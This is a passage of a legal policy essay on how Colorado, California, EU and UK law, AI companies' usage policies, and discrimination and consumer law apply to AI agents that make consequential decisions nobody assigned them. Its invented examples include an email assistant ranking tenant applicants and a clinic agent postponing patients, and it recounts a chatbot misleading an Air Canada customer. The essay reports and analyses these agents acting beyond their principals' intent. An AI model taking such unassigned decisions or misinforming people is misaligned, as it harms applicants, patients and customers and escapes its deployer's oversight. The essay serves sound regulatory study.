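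The clinic's patients lose out because the legislature exempted most of health care from these duties. The agent's choice otherwise looks like a consequential decision, since a five-week delay restricts access to health care. The exemption covers any organisation subject to HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, when it operates in Colorado, and HIPAA reaches nearly every clinic that bills insurers electronically. Such a clinic need only give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, with extra disclosures if ADMT decides who gets financial help. A hospital that postponed ten thousand appointments could therefore rely on a line in its patient leaflet, even though a landlord with one flat would have to explain himself to fifty-two people.

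### What the provider owes

Colorado regulates deployers based on actual use but providers based on intended purpose. A provider must supply documentation about limitations, training data and proper use only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the product to influence consequential decisions. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the duty the same way. The landlord would therefore have to explain the tool's role even though its provider has no duty to give him this documentation. The act allows for this by requiring him to disclose some technical details only if the provider has given them to him.

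Companies further up the supply chain have more protection. The maker of a component, such as a language model, counts as a developer only if it designed or marketed the component for use in a covered ADMT. Even then, it is exempt if somebody built the component into such a system without its "actual knowledge". This exemption is much easier to qualify for than one based on what the company should have known. It also gives a company some reason not to monitor its customers' activity, since monitoring could give it actual knowledge. The August draft would require companies that build covered products on other firms' language models to obtain the model maker's documentation and pass it on, but there may be nothing to pass on if the maker isn't required to provide any.

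For claims under Colorado's discrimination laws, the act requires courts to divide liability between deployer and provider according to their relative fault. If an applicant wins $10,000 against a landlord who used a product sold for tenant screening, and the court puts 30% of the fault on the provider, the provider's share is $3,000. If the landlord had instead used an email assistant for a purpose its provider had neither intended nor marketed, the provider would not be liable under this rule. Neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, but a provider that complied with its documentation duties keeps its contractual protection against unintended uses.

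The landlord therefore bears nearly all the responsibility for an undesignated decision. That might be reasonable if he chose to use an email assistant for tenant selection against its maker's advice. It is much less reasonable if the agent supplied the criteria without his knowledge. Colorado's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an ADMT into a covered one, but only by a "deliberate change", and nobody made one here.

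### The rules and the lawsuit

The Colorado attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups were still asking for changes and more time at the public hearing on 26 October. Final rules do not appear to have been published by early December. According to a cover letter that Crenshaw quotes, early enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". An undesignated decision is almost never intentional, so landlords like this one face little risk of enforcement in the first months.

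In April 2026, the AI company xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 act in federal court. The National Law Review reports that the court paused enforcement on 27 April at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. It adds that the new act makes many of xAI's claims moot by removing the duties on algorithmic discrimination that the lawsuit mainly attacked. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) still described the case as continuing and enforcement as suspended. But the court ordered the pause seventeen days before the governor signed the new act, so it probably does not prevent the state from enforcing that act.

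### California and the human in the loop

California's privacy regulator has written rules on ADMT that also take effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares them with Colorado's act and Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Californian details come from *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a comparison written for the privacy profession's main association.

| | Colorado | California | GDPR Article 22 |
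|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Access, eligibility, selection and terms in seven domains | Provision or denial of finance, housing, education, employment or health care | Any with legal or similarly significant effects |
| Role of the technology | More than a minimal factor that affects the outcome | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Makes the decision alone |
| Who must comply | Anyone doing business in the state, with exemptions by sector | Businesses above size or data thresholds | Almost any organisation that handles personal data |
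| Before the decision | Short notice, which can be public | Detailed notice, including any right to opt out | A legal ground for automating the decision |
| Afterwards | Explanation, correction and human review | Explanation on request, and a human appeal if there is no opt-out | Human intervention and a chance to contest |

As written, California's rule sets a much higher threshold. A system substantially replaces human decision-making only if no human is properly involved. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have authority to change the result. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, urged Colorado to move closer to this standard and to presume that general-purpose tools are exempt when a human keeps full authority.

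California's higher threshold makes almost no difference for agents that act alone. The landlord, the clinic manager and the shop's staff analysed nothing before the agents acted, so all three agents replaced human decision-making in California's sense. The threshold does matter for an assistant that recommends eight applicants and waits for the landlord's approval. California's rules do not apply if he reads all sixty messages before agreeing with the list, but they could if he clicks "approve" without reading them.

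California's rules cover businesses that have annual revenue above roughly $28 million, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A landlord with one flat falls far short of all three thresholds. A letting company with thousands of flats might be covered, although it could argue that withholding a viewing is not yet a "denial" of housing. Colorado's broader wording, which includes selection and access, leaves less room for that argument. The shop's refunds fall outside California's list of domains, whatever the shop's size. The clinic's agent made a choice about health care, but California's privacy statute largely exempts patient information that medical privacy law already governs, so the clinic would probably not be covered either.

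### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The GDPR has no list of domains. Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, including health data.

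In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused. When the person asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its customers made the lending decisions. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

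This reasoning helps when several agents share a decision. If the clinic splits its scheduling among agents, a prediction that largely settles who waits may already count as a decision. The clinic cannot avoid Article 22 by pointing out that the scoring agent never rescheduled anyone. Its position is weak in any case, because attendance records can reveal a lot about someone's health, a five-week wait may well be a significant effect, and patients did not explicitly consent to automated postponement.

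The landlord is probably in breach as well. Losing the chance of a home could easily be a significant effect, and the GDPR's exception for purely personal or household activity is unlikely to cover someone who lets property for money. Automation probably wasn't necessary to enter into a lease, since he could have read the sixty messages in an evening. Whether the shop's refusals have a significant effect depends on the item and the customer's means. This is fair to the customer but makes the rule hard for the shop to apply, because its agent has no information about customers' savings.

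In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, in a data law package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI. The revision would recast the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision instead. That would make the landlord's argument about his lease much stronger, but he would still have to offer human intervention. The UK, which kept the GDPR after Brexit, has already relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data.

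### Usage policies as private triggers

AI companies' contracts can impose conditions on actual use even where no law does. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit customers from automating high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas such as housing, employment, credit, insurance and medical matters. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in similar areas unless a human supervises them. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires customers to have a qualified professional review consumer-facing output in areas such as health care, employment and housing before it takes effect, and to disclose that they used AI.

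Under policies like these, the landlord is in breach because he let the agent choose tenants without review. The clinic probably is too, if moving patients counts as a medical decision, and it has no HIPAA exemption here. The shop's refunds fall outside the areas the policies name. The outcomes resemble those in Colorado, but the affected people have no contract with the AI company, so they cannot enforce its policy. The company can cut off the customer if it notices the breach, which might protect future applicants. A customer who does not realise that the agent is choosing tenants will not arrange a review.

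Policies that allow high-stakes decisions with human review also arguably do not satisfy Colorado's exemption for natural-language tools, which requires a policy that prohibits using generated content in such decisions. A provider that wants the exemption will presumably ban this use outright in its own terms, even if the company that supplies its model does not.

### Giving notice of an unexpected decision

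All these rules share the difficulty that a deployer cannot tell people about a decision beforehand if it does not know the decision is coming. Colorado's text suggests that this difficulty cannot be avoided by saying that a deployer "uses" an agent only for decisions it knows about. The attorney general must normally give a violator sixty days to fix a violation that can be fixed, but may skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. That distinction would make little sense if only knowing violations counted. So the landlord can break the law without realising it, and the objection that he could not have complied is a serious one.

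Colorado's public notice option partly answers it. A deployer can meet the prior notice duty by keeping a prominent notice near any interaction in which a consequential decision "may occur". The landlord could add a sentence to his advertisement: "I use an AI agent that may influence who is offered a viewing." He would not have to predict what the agent will do, but he would have to recognise that an assistant with access to his inbox and calendar might choose who gets a viewing. A clinic or shop could put a similar line on its booking or returns page.

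The notice is easy to give because it contains so little. If every business that uses an agent posts the same sentence, people will skim or ignore it, as they do cookie banners. California requires a more useful notice, which must include how the system works, which categories of personal information affect the output, and what happens to people who opt out. But nobody can write such a notice for a decision they have not foreseen. Article 22 is harder still to satisfy with a standing notice, because the organisation needs a legal ground for the decision, and a sentence on a website is not explicit consent. In effect, EU law requires deployers to prevent an agent from making significant decisions until they have established that it is allowed to make them.

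Duties that arise after the decision are more promising. Colorado's thirty days give a deployer time to discover what its agent has done. A landlord who didn't foresee the ranking can still check the agent's records the following week, find the fifty-two applicants below the line and send them explanations. This works only if the agent records whom it passed over and why, and the landlord reads the record. EPIC, one of the groups that had asked for clearer coverage of ChatGPT, testified in October that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

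Affected people cannot sue under the new act for a missing notice. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

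## Coverage by what an agent can do

A capability-based trigger relies on an agent's independence, permissions and reach, which people can know before the agent acts. The landlord knew he had connected his AI assistant to his inbox and calendar, even though he did not know it would rank sixty applicants.

The case for such a trigger is strongest for general agents. Faroldi (2026), in *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, a policy brief from the University of Pavia, points out that these agents are valuable because they do whatever their users need. A provider could declare its agent's purpose to be "helping users", but that is too broad to identify specific risks, and a narrower purpose would misdescribe the product. A law that depends on someone stating in advance what an agent will decide will therefore miss many of a general agent's decisions.

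An agent's permissions are easier to establish because they exist before it runs, usually as a list in its software that an inspector can read. They don't change when the agent's marketing changes or when someone gives it a vague instruction.

The law already limits some human agents in this way. *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) notes that under German commercial law, a person with general authority to act for a business still cannot sell the whole business or its land. This limit doesn't require anyone to predict which employees would try. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the law and economics of human agents to AI, and doubts that monitoring will work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at unprecedented speed and scale, which is a reason to consider what an agent can do before it starts.

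People use "capability" to mean either the power of the underlying language model or the actions a particular deployed agent is allowed to take. A very powerful model that can only summarise newsletters cannot keep anyone out of a flat, but a much weaker one can if it has an inbox, a calendar and permission to send email.

### The power of the model

Kaminski and Selbst's *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* describes the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models as a later addition that departs from its product-safety design. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

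The amount of computation is a rough proxy for what a model can do. The rules take some account of agents, because the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and says that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can comply. It specifies four systemic risks: loss of human control over a model, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Providers must also look for other systemic risks. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, but the harm must stem from a model's most advanced capabilities and be able to spread at scale. A model used in letting assistants across Europe might conceivably meet that definition if it marked down benefit claimants, but one landlord's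 ranking does not.

California's SB 53 aims at even larger harms. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, these large developers must publish a framework for managing risk and normally send the state a summary, every three months, of any catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models. Any developer covered by the law must publish a transparency report before releasing a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

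SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to about fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. If each refused applicant lost $2,000 in extra rent and fees, the damage would reach $1 billion only after half a million refusals. The incidents that developers must report are similarly severe. The law firm Goodwin's briefing *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists among them harm from a catastrophic risk and model tampering that results in death or injury.

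Legislators wrote these laws to prevent disasters. They are a poor model for a law on undesignated decisions, partly because the harms they cover are so large. They also place duties on the company that trained the model, which knows nothing about the flat. Hacker and Holweg explain that an agent's builder does not normally become a model provider by giving a model tools and instructions. Under European Commission guidelines, the builder usually has to retrain the model with about a third of the original computation to become one. So the company that connected the model to the landlord's inbox has none of these duties.

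Computation is also a bad measure of an agent's power over applicants, because a small model that falls below every threshold could rank sixty emails.

The rules for models could still help a little. Providers of general-purpose models must give technical documentation to companies that build on them, and Nannini and colleagues say that the provider of a high-risk agent has to take the model's known limitations into account. A careful company could use a warning that a model tends to treat housing benefit as a bad sign. It is unclear how far the model's provider must look for such problems. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, ask what providers of systemic-risk models must assess when they can foresee that others will build agents on those models. They also ask who should deal with harm that arises only when several agents interact, as in the version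 of the clinic with three agents. Even good answers would give the patient no remedy of her own, because the Act, as Kaminski and Selbst note, contains no individual right of redress.

### The actions an agent may take

The second meaning of capability is more promising. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) finds that agents do not fit neatly into either the high-risk category or the rules for general-purpose models, and that much of their risk depends on choices made at deployment. Hacker and Holweg say that an agent that can serve many purposes counts as a general-purpose AI system even if its deployer restricts it to a few, but they say this status brings almost no extra duties.

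*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels of autonomy based on how general the agent's tasks are, whether the user or the system decides when and how to act, and how freely the agent can access outside tools. At levels 1 and 2 the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision, and at level 5 it works with minimal human involvement. The brief uses British law on self-driving cars as its model, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the technology when the car drives itself.

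Interface mainly wants to help courts decide who should pay for harm, but suggests that the levels could also determine which systems a regulation covers. The levels would give companies a reason to build in controls. If level 5 brought stricter duties, a developer might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 agent that asks before it spends money. Interface also warns against letting users off too easily, because they might deploy very independent agents carelessly if they expected somebody else to pay.

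The landlord's assistant would be hard to place at any one level. It decided how to choose among applicants, which suggests a high level, but it had only two tools and one task. Interface puts the point where responsibility begins to move at level 3 in its summary, but at level 4 later on. It also acknowledges that nobody has a good way to measure autonomy in real settings.

A bigger problem is that autonomy is a poor predictor of who gets hurt. An agent that writes and tests software all night may never affect anyone's access to anything. An assistant that shows the landlord a ranked list and waits for him to click is less autonomous than the one he has, but if he clicks without reading, the same fifty-two people lose their chance.

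Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's provider should first make an exhaustive inventory of the actions the agent can take outside itself, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They intend the inventory to help identify which existing laws apply. A legislature could go further and attach certain duties to any agent whose inventory includes specific abilities, such as changing a booking or refusing a payment.

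An inventory has to describe the particular agent, because broad product types are misleading. Nannini and colleagues' table of common agents marks a whole health care category, including scheduling, as high-risk, but would put the landlord's assistant among the lightly regulated products.

Faroldi objects to approaches that rely on listing harms in advance. He argues that a coffee machine can go wrong in only a few ways, but an agent can combine harmless actions in sequences that no developer anticipated, and its actions also change how likely and how severe the harm is. He thinks better testing would not solve this problem, because it follows from what a general agent is.

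This seems right about the content of an agent's decisions but overstated for office agents, whose permissions greatly limit what they can do. The landlord's assistant can write almost anything in an email, but it cannot move money or open a medical record. Faroldi himself accepts that risk can be measured for agents in confined settings. One of his methods adds up the probabilities that the agent will break each of a set of rules. Suppose that in tests on invented rental inboxes, the assistant breaks a rule against ranking people by income in 30% of runs and a rule against leaving anyone without a reply in 90%. Its score is 0.3 + 0.9, or 1.2 expected violations per run. The calculation is simple, but testers can do it only if they have already thought of rental inboxes and those two rules.

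Faroldi would also control general agents in a different way, by building them to recognise legal norms and treat those norms as reasons for acting. This depends on how companies train agents, which a legal trigger cannot settle.

### The layer that coordinates agents

Permissions are harder to judge when several agents share a job. Hacker and Holweg call for a fundamental shift in oversight toward the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents. This software splits a task into parts, assigns each part to an agent, keeps a shared memory, settles conflicts between agents, and can pause for human approval. A coordinating agent can spread a mistake through everything it supervises.

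If the clinic splits its scheduling among three agents, the coordinating software may be the only place where anyone can see the whole postponement. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (2026) describes how such software might check the agents' decisions. Its orchestrator verifies that the decisions, taken together, respect the organisation's legal, financial and operational limits, and that each agent's role matches the actions and data it may use. It does not try to improve results. At the clinic, an orchestrator like this could hold back any change that made a patient wait more than two extra weeks.

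None of Hacker and Holweg's specific proposals sets out what the law should require of this layer. The closest is a possible new category of "GPAI agents" (general-purpose AI agents), for widely used agents that other companies build on. Their examples include a coordinating agent and a general "person evaluator" that employers, universities and hospitals could all connect to their own systems. Regulating such an agent once would be cheaper than making every customer assess it separately. It would also cover risks that come from an agent's tools and memory, as well as agents whose models are too small to fall under the systemic-risk rules.

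Against this, they argue that most of the risk originates in the underlying model, which the Act already covers, and that another layer of duties would be costly for the many small firms that build agents. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform, though the case may grow stronger as agents become more independent. Their first argument is weak for undesignated decisions. Somebody at the clinic or its supplier gave the model access to the appointment book, and no rule about the model would have changed that.

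Oversight of the coordinating layer doesn't cover the landlord's assistant, which works alone. It may also be unclear who is responsible for the layer when several companies are involved. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, explains that multi-agent risks emerge from interactions at deployment, while the factors behind them are spread among the companies that make the models, design the systems and set them up.

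### Three agents and a choir

Suppose a choir secretary buys the same email assistant as the landlord and uses it to answer members' questions and enter rehearsals in a shared calendar. The table lists what each of the four agents can do. A legislature could use any row as a threshold for coverage.

| Possible threshold | Shop | Landlord | Clinic | Choir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts without approval of each step | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
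| Can send messages to people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can change a calendar or appointment book | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can pay out money | Yes | No | No | No |
| Can open patient records | No | No | Yes | No |
| Handles requests for refunds, housing or health care | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The first two thresholds cover all four agents and would cover nearly every other office agent. The calendar threshold covers the landlord's and the clinic's agents, but it also covers the choir's and misses the shop's. The money threshold covers only the shop's agent, whose decisions are usually less serious than those of the landlord's or the clinic's.

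This last result reflects a common bias in rules about agents' authority, which tend to protect the agent's owner and the people it makes deals with. Hacker and Holweg propose a "traffic light" system that would show outsiders how much authority an agent has, and a list of transactions that no agent could complete without extra safeguards, perhaps including those above €1 million. These ideas are sensible for contracts, but they miss the harm the landlord's agent did by not offering people anything, since that doesn't commit the landlord to a deal. The agent could have a green light for arranging viewings and still leave out the applicant on housing benefit.

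The landlord's assistant and the choir's have identical permissions. Only the last row distinguishes them, and it describes what people use the agent for. The "affected persons" in Nannini and colleagues' inventory also depend on how the agent is used. An inventory that works as a trigger is therefore partly use-based, and it has some of the weaknesses of use-based triggers. The choir's answer in the last row is correct today, but it would be out of date if the choir set up a hardship fund and members began emailing to ask for help with their rent.

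Narrowing an agent's permissions might help more than setting a better threshold. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft EU cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them. With read-only access, the landlord's assistant could still have ranked the sixty applicants, but the landlord would have had to send the invitations himself and might have wondered about the applicants he wasn't inviting. Having to do this himself would also have removed much of his reason for buying an agent.

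### Light duties by capability, heavier ones by use

The main objection to capability-based triggers is that they cover nearly everything. Hacker and Holweg cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in early 2025. If every agent that can send email needed a risk assessment before sale, even the choir would have to pay for one, and regulators would receive more paperwork than they could read.

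Some of the heavier duties would also make little sense for an agent that isn't meant for a particular use. For example, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate. Gardhouse and Oueslati observe that this assumes a standard for judging outputs right or wrong, and that no such standard exists for an agent allocating housing assistance when it must balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention. Testing the accuracy of an assistant that might do anything would be even harder.

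A good reply is that different duties can have different triggers, as they already do to some extent under the AI Act. Since August 2026, providers have had to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. Hacker and Holweg interpret this duty as depending on what the system can do and how it interacts with people, even if a deployer restricts it to a narrow task. The heavier duties for high-risk systems depend instead on the uses listed in Annex III.

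The light duty in the Act is not much use here, however. Hacker and Holweg read it as covering a live chat but not an email that an agent writes to a restaurant, because the recipient does not interact with the system. The shop's refusals and the clinic's texts would then need no label, although a customer who argues with the shop's agent over several emails could fairly claim to be interacting with it. The duty would not help the applicants who heard nothing, because there was no message to label.

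Logging would be more useful, and Interface recommends making it mandatory for agents' decisions. Hacker and Holweg warn that recording every step could be technically difficult and would use an enormous amount of storage and energy. A log meant to reveal undesignated decisions has to start from the incoming requests. Recording only what the agent does to the outside world would use less storage and energy, but the landlord's log would then contain eight invitations and no trace of the other fifty-two people. One line for each message, recording what the agent did about it and why, would give the landlord sixty lines. The stated reasons might be unreliable, but he could at least see who got no answer.

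Heavier duties could begin once the agent makes decisions in a sensitive area. Hacker and Holweg propose a compulsory oversight protocol for agents in high-risk uses, which would set minimum intervals between reviews, define what the reviewer must check and require a written record. Colorado's duties to explain a decision and offer human review could start at the same point. The log would connect the two stages by letting the deployer discover a use that nobody planned. So that deployers don't benefit from never checking the log, a legislature could treat them as knowing whatever a reasonable check would have shown.

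This combination would be a very small burden for the choir. It would still depend on somebody reading the log, and Kolt's doubts about monitoring apply more to a hospital with ten thousand appointments than to a landlord with one flat. The log would also be a new store of personal information about applicants and patients, which the deployer would have to protect and eventually delete. The combination helps most when a decision takes effect slowly. A weekly check at the clinic would find the postponed patients in time to give many of them an earlier appointment, but a landlord who checked weekly might already have signed a lease.

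## Coverage by result: discrimination, consumer and liability law

Once the landlord has signed a lease with one of his eight visitors, no explanation or review will get anyone else the flat. Some laws only start to matter then. An applicant who lost her viewing because of her race, or a customer who didn't get a repair the shop owed her, may have a claim whatever the software was for.

Relying on such laws has several advantages. They apply even if nobody recognised the decision in advance, so it makes no difference that the landlord thought he was delegating email. The provider gains nothing by calling its product an assistant, because a court will look at what happened to the applicant, not at how the product was marketed. The choir that uses the same software for rehearsals has harmed nobody, so it isn't liable. Legislators don't have to guess which uses will turn out to be sensitive,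 and judges have decades of practice in applying these rules to shop staff, letting agents and receptionists. Businesses can also choose their own precautions. The landlord, for example, can read the emails himself, write down his criteria or buy a better agent.

However, each of these laws covers only particular wrongs, so the affected person has to show that she suffered one of them, not just that the outcome was bad.

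### Refunds and a chatbot's promise

The best-known case about a refund and an AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown. The chatbot's answer linked to a page that contradicted it. Moffatt bought full-price flights in both directions and applied for the discount within a week, but the airline refused it. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

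Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also pointed out that the correct rule was on the linked page, and it relied on contract terms that it never produced. The tribunal took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

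Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which required proof that the airline owed a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had been careless about it, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted all five points. It held that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

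Business Law Today concedes that this was not a court decision and that no court has to follow it. But the principle is ordinary, and a business that blames its software will probably do no better elsewhere. Since October 2026, a similar Connecticut statute has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

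Unlike Moffatt, where people at Air Canada refused to pay money that a chatbot had promised, the shop's case involves an agent that itself refused a refund. The customer needs to prove only what the shop owed her, not who or what refused her. In the UK, buyers can normally reject faulty goods for a full refund only in the first thirty days. After that, they must usually accept a repair or replacement first. If a fault appears within six months of delivery, the law presumes that it was there at delivery. So the agent may have been right to refuse an immediate refund for a fridge that failed after seven weeks, but it was wrong to close the ticket and leave the customer with nothing. EU law similarly requires sellers to put faulty goods right for at least two years.

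If the agent's email suggested that she had no rights left, the shop may also have misled her, which is itself a breach of consumer law. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for such breaches without going to court first. A customer who had changed her mind about a working fridge would have no claim unless the shop had promised refunds for that.

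Results-based law works better here than in the flat or appointment cases because the customer knows about the refusal, has a receipt, and can win even if nobody finds out how the agent decided.

### Tenants: intent and effect

The US Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in renting on seven grounds, which the federal housing department lists as race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin (HUD, 2026). Receiving housing benefit is not among them, so an agent that marks down everyone who receives it breaks the act only if this disadvantages a protected group. The act also exempts some small landlords, such as those who live in a building with no more than four homes and let the others.

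Many US states and cities ban discrimination by source of income directly, although some exempt small landlords too. England's ban fits the invented case almost exactly. Since May 2026, the Renters' Rights Act 2025 has barred landlords from stopping people viewing a home because they receive benefits. Landlords may still check whether an applicant can afford the rent.

US law distinguishes intentional discrimination from disparate impact. A landlord discriminates intentionally if he treats an applicant worse because of a protected characteristic. A practice has a disparate impact if it looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group more than others without a good enough reason. Suppose the landlord accepts only people with permanent jobs, and this excludes a far larger share of disabled applicants than of others. He can defend the practice by showing that he needs reliable rent. An applicant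 can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice, such as accepting a guarantor, would serve that purpose just as well.

A landlord's agent could leave evidence of intentional discrimination. If its record shows that it rejected a family because small children are noisy, the landlord would probably be liable even though he never wrote that criterion, since he let his software apply it. If the agent instead favoured tidy covering notes, and most of the applicants with untidy ones were recent immigrants, they could bring only a disparate impact claim, because nobody intended to exclude them.

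The leading case about tenant-screening software was also about disparate impact. According to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, two rental applicants and a community organisation sued the screening company SafeRent in May 2022. SafeRent gave each applicant a score based partly on credit history, including debts unrelated to renting. The score ignored housing vouchers, even though public authorities pay, on average, more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent. The plaintiffs alleged that Black and Hispanic voucher holders therefore received unfairly low scores. They cited research that found median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

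SafeRent replied that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the final decision, ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reported. In July 2023 the judge refused to dismiss the housing claims, ruling that the Fair Housing Act could apply to a company that was not a landlord and that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that property owners relied solely on SafeRent's score.

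The company settled for $2.275 million. It also agreed not to provide scores for voucher holders for five years, and to make its customers certify, before requesting a score, that the applicant has no voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) states that the settlement is not an admission of liability, and no court has decided whether the scores were discriminatory.

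SafeRent applied one scoring system to applicants across Massachusetts, so the plaintiffs could measure a pattern. The landlord's agent made up its criteria for a single flat. Suppose the landlord has sixty applicants, twenty of them Black, and only one of the eight who get a viewing is Black. If the eight were chosen at random, Black applicants would get one viewing or none about 18% of the time, so this result is very weak evidence of discrimination. The Supreme Court made such claims even harder in its 2015 *Inclusive Communities* ruling, which remarked that a one-time decision may not be a policy. A pattern might appear if someone compared a thousand landlords who used the same assistant. An applicant could not make that comparison, though the provider perhaps could.

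### The federal retreat from disparate impact

When an AI agent makes a decision nobody assigned to it, nobody intends that decision to discriminate, so the people it harms depend heavily on the disparate impact standard, which does not require proof of intent. The US government has been abandoning that standard for much of 2025 and 2026.

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to give enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the disparate-impact standard from its regulations under Title VI, the law against race discrimination in federally funded programmes. The Transportation Department followed in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education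 Department in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The change is not complete for housing. In January 2026, HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations under the Fair Housing Act. In August, it proposed the same for its Title VI regulations in a supplemental notice (HUD, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become final by early December.

In its August notice, HUD argues that disparate-impact liability encourages organisations to balance outcomes by race, which may itself be unlawful. It also objects that organisations have to pay for investigations because they may not otherwise know about unintended disparities. The first argument is a serious objection to the whole doctrine, but the second is much weaker when an agent makes the decisions. A letting company that never checks whom its agent turns away will not discover a problem,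 and the cost of checking is small compared with the harm of excluding people from housing for years.

An applicant can still sue for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court recognised such claims in 2015 and HUD cannot overrule it. HUD stated in its January notice that its disparate-impact proposal does not affect any rights. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts, without the agency's test to guide them, would have to decide when such claims succeed.

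The larger loss is in public enforcement. An applicant without the money for a lawyer could once hope that a federal agency would take up her complaint. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general have promised to keep enforcing civil rights law, including in housing and health care, which helps people in those states. NFHA's *2026 Fair Housing Trends Report* (2026) describes attempts to cut federal funding for local fair housing groups, which forced some to close temporarily and most to reduce their services. Together with the Justice Department, these groups handled 20,805 complaints in 2025, down from 24,001 the year before, but NFHA does not believe that discrimination fell.

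### When a software supplier is liable

A landlord with one flat has little money and did not design the software, so an applicant might prefer to sue the software's supplier. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is the main test of when an applicant can do so. According to Chang's *Stanford Law Review* essay *Algorithm as Agent*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's recruitment platform. He got none of them, and the rejections often came within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

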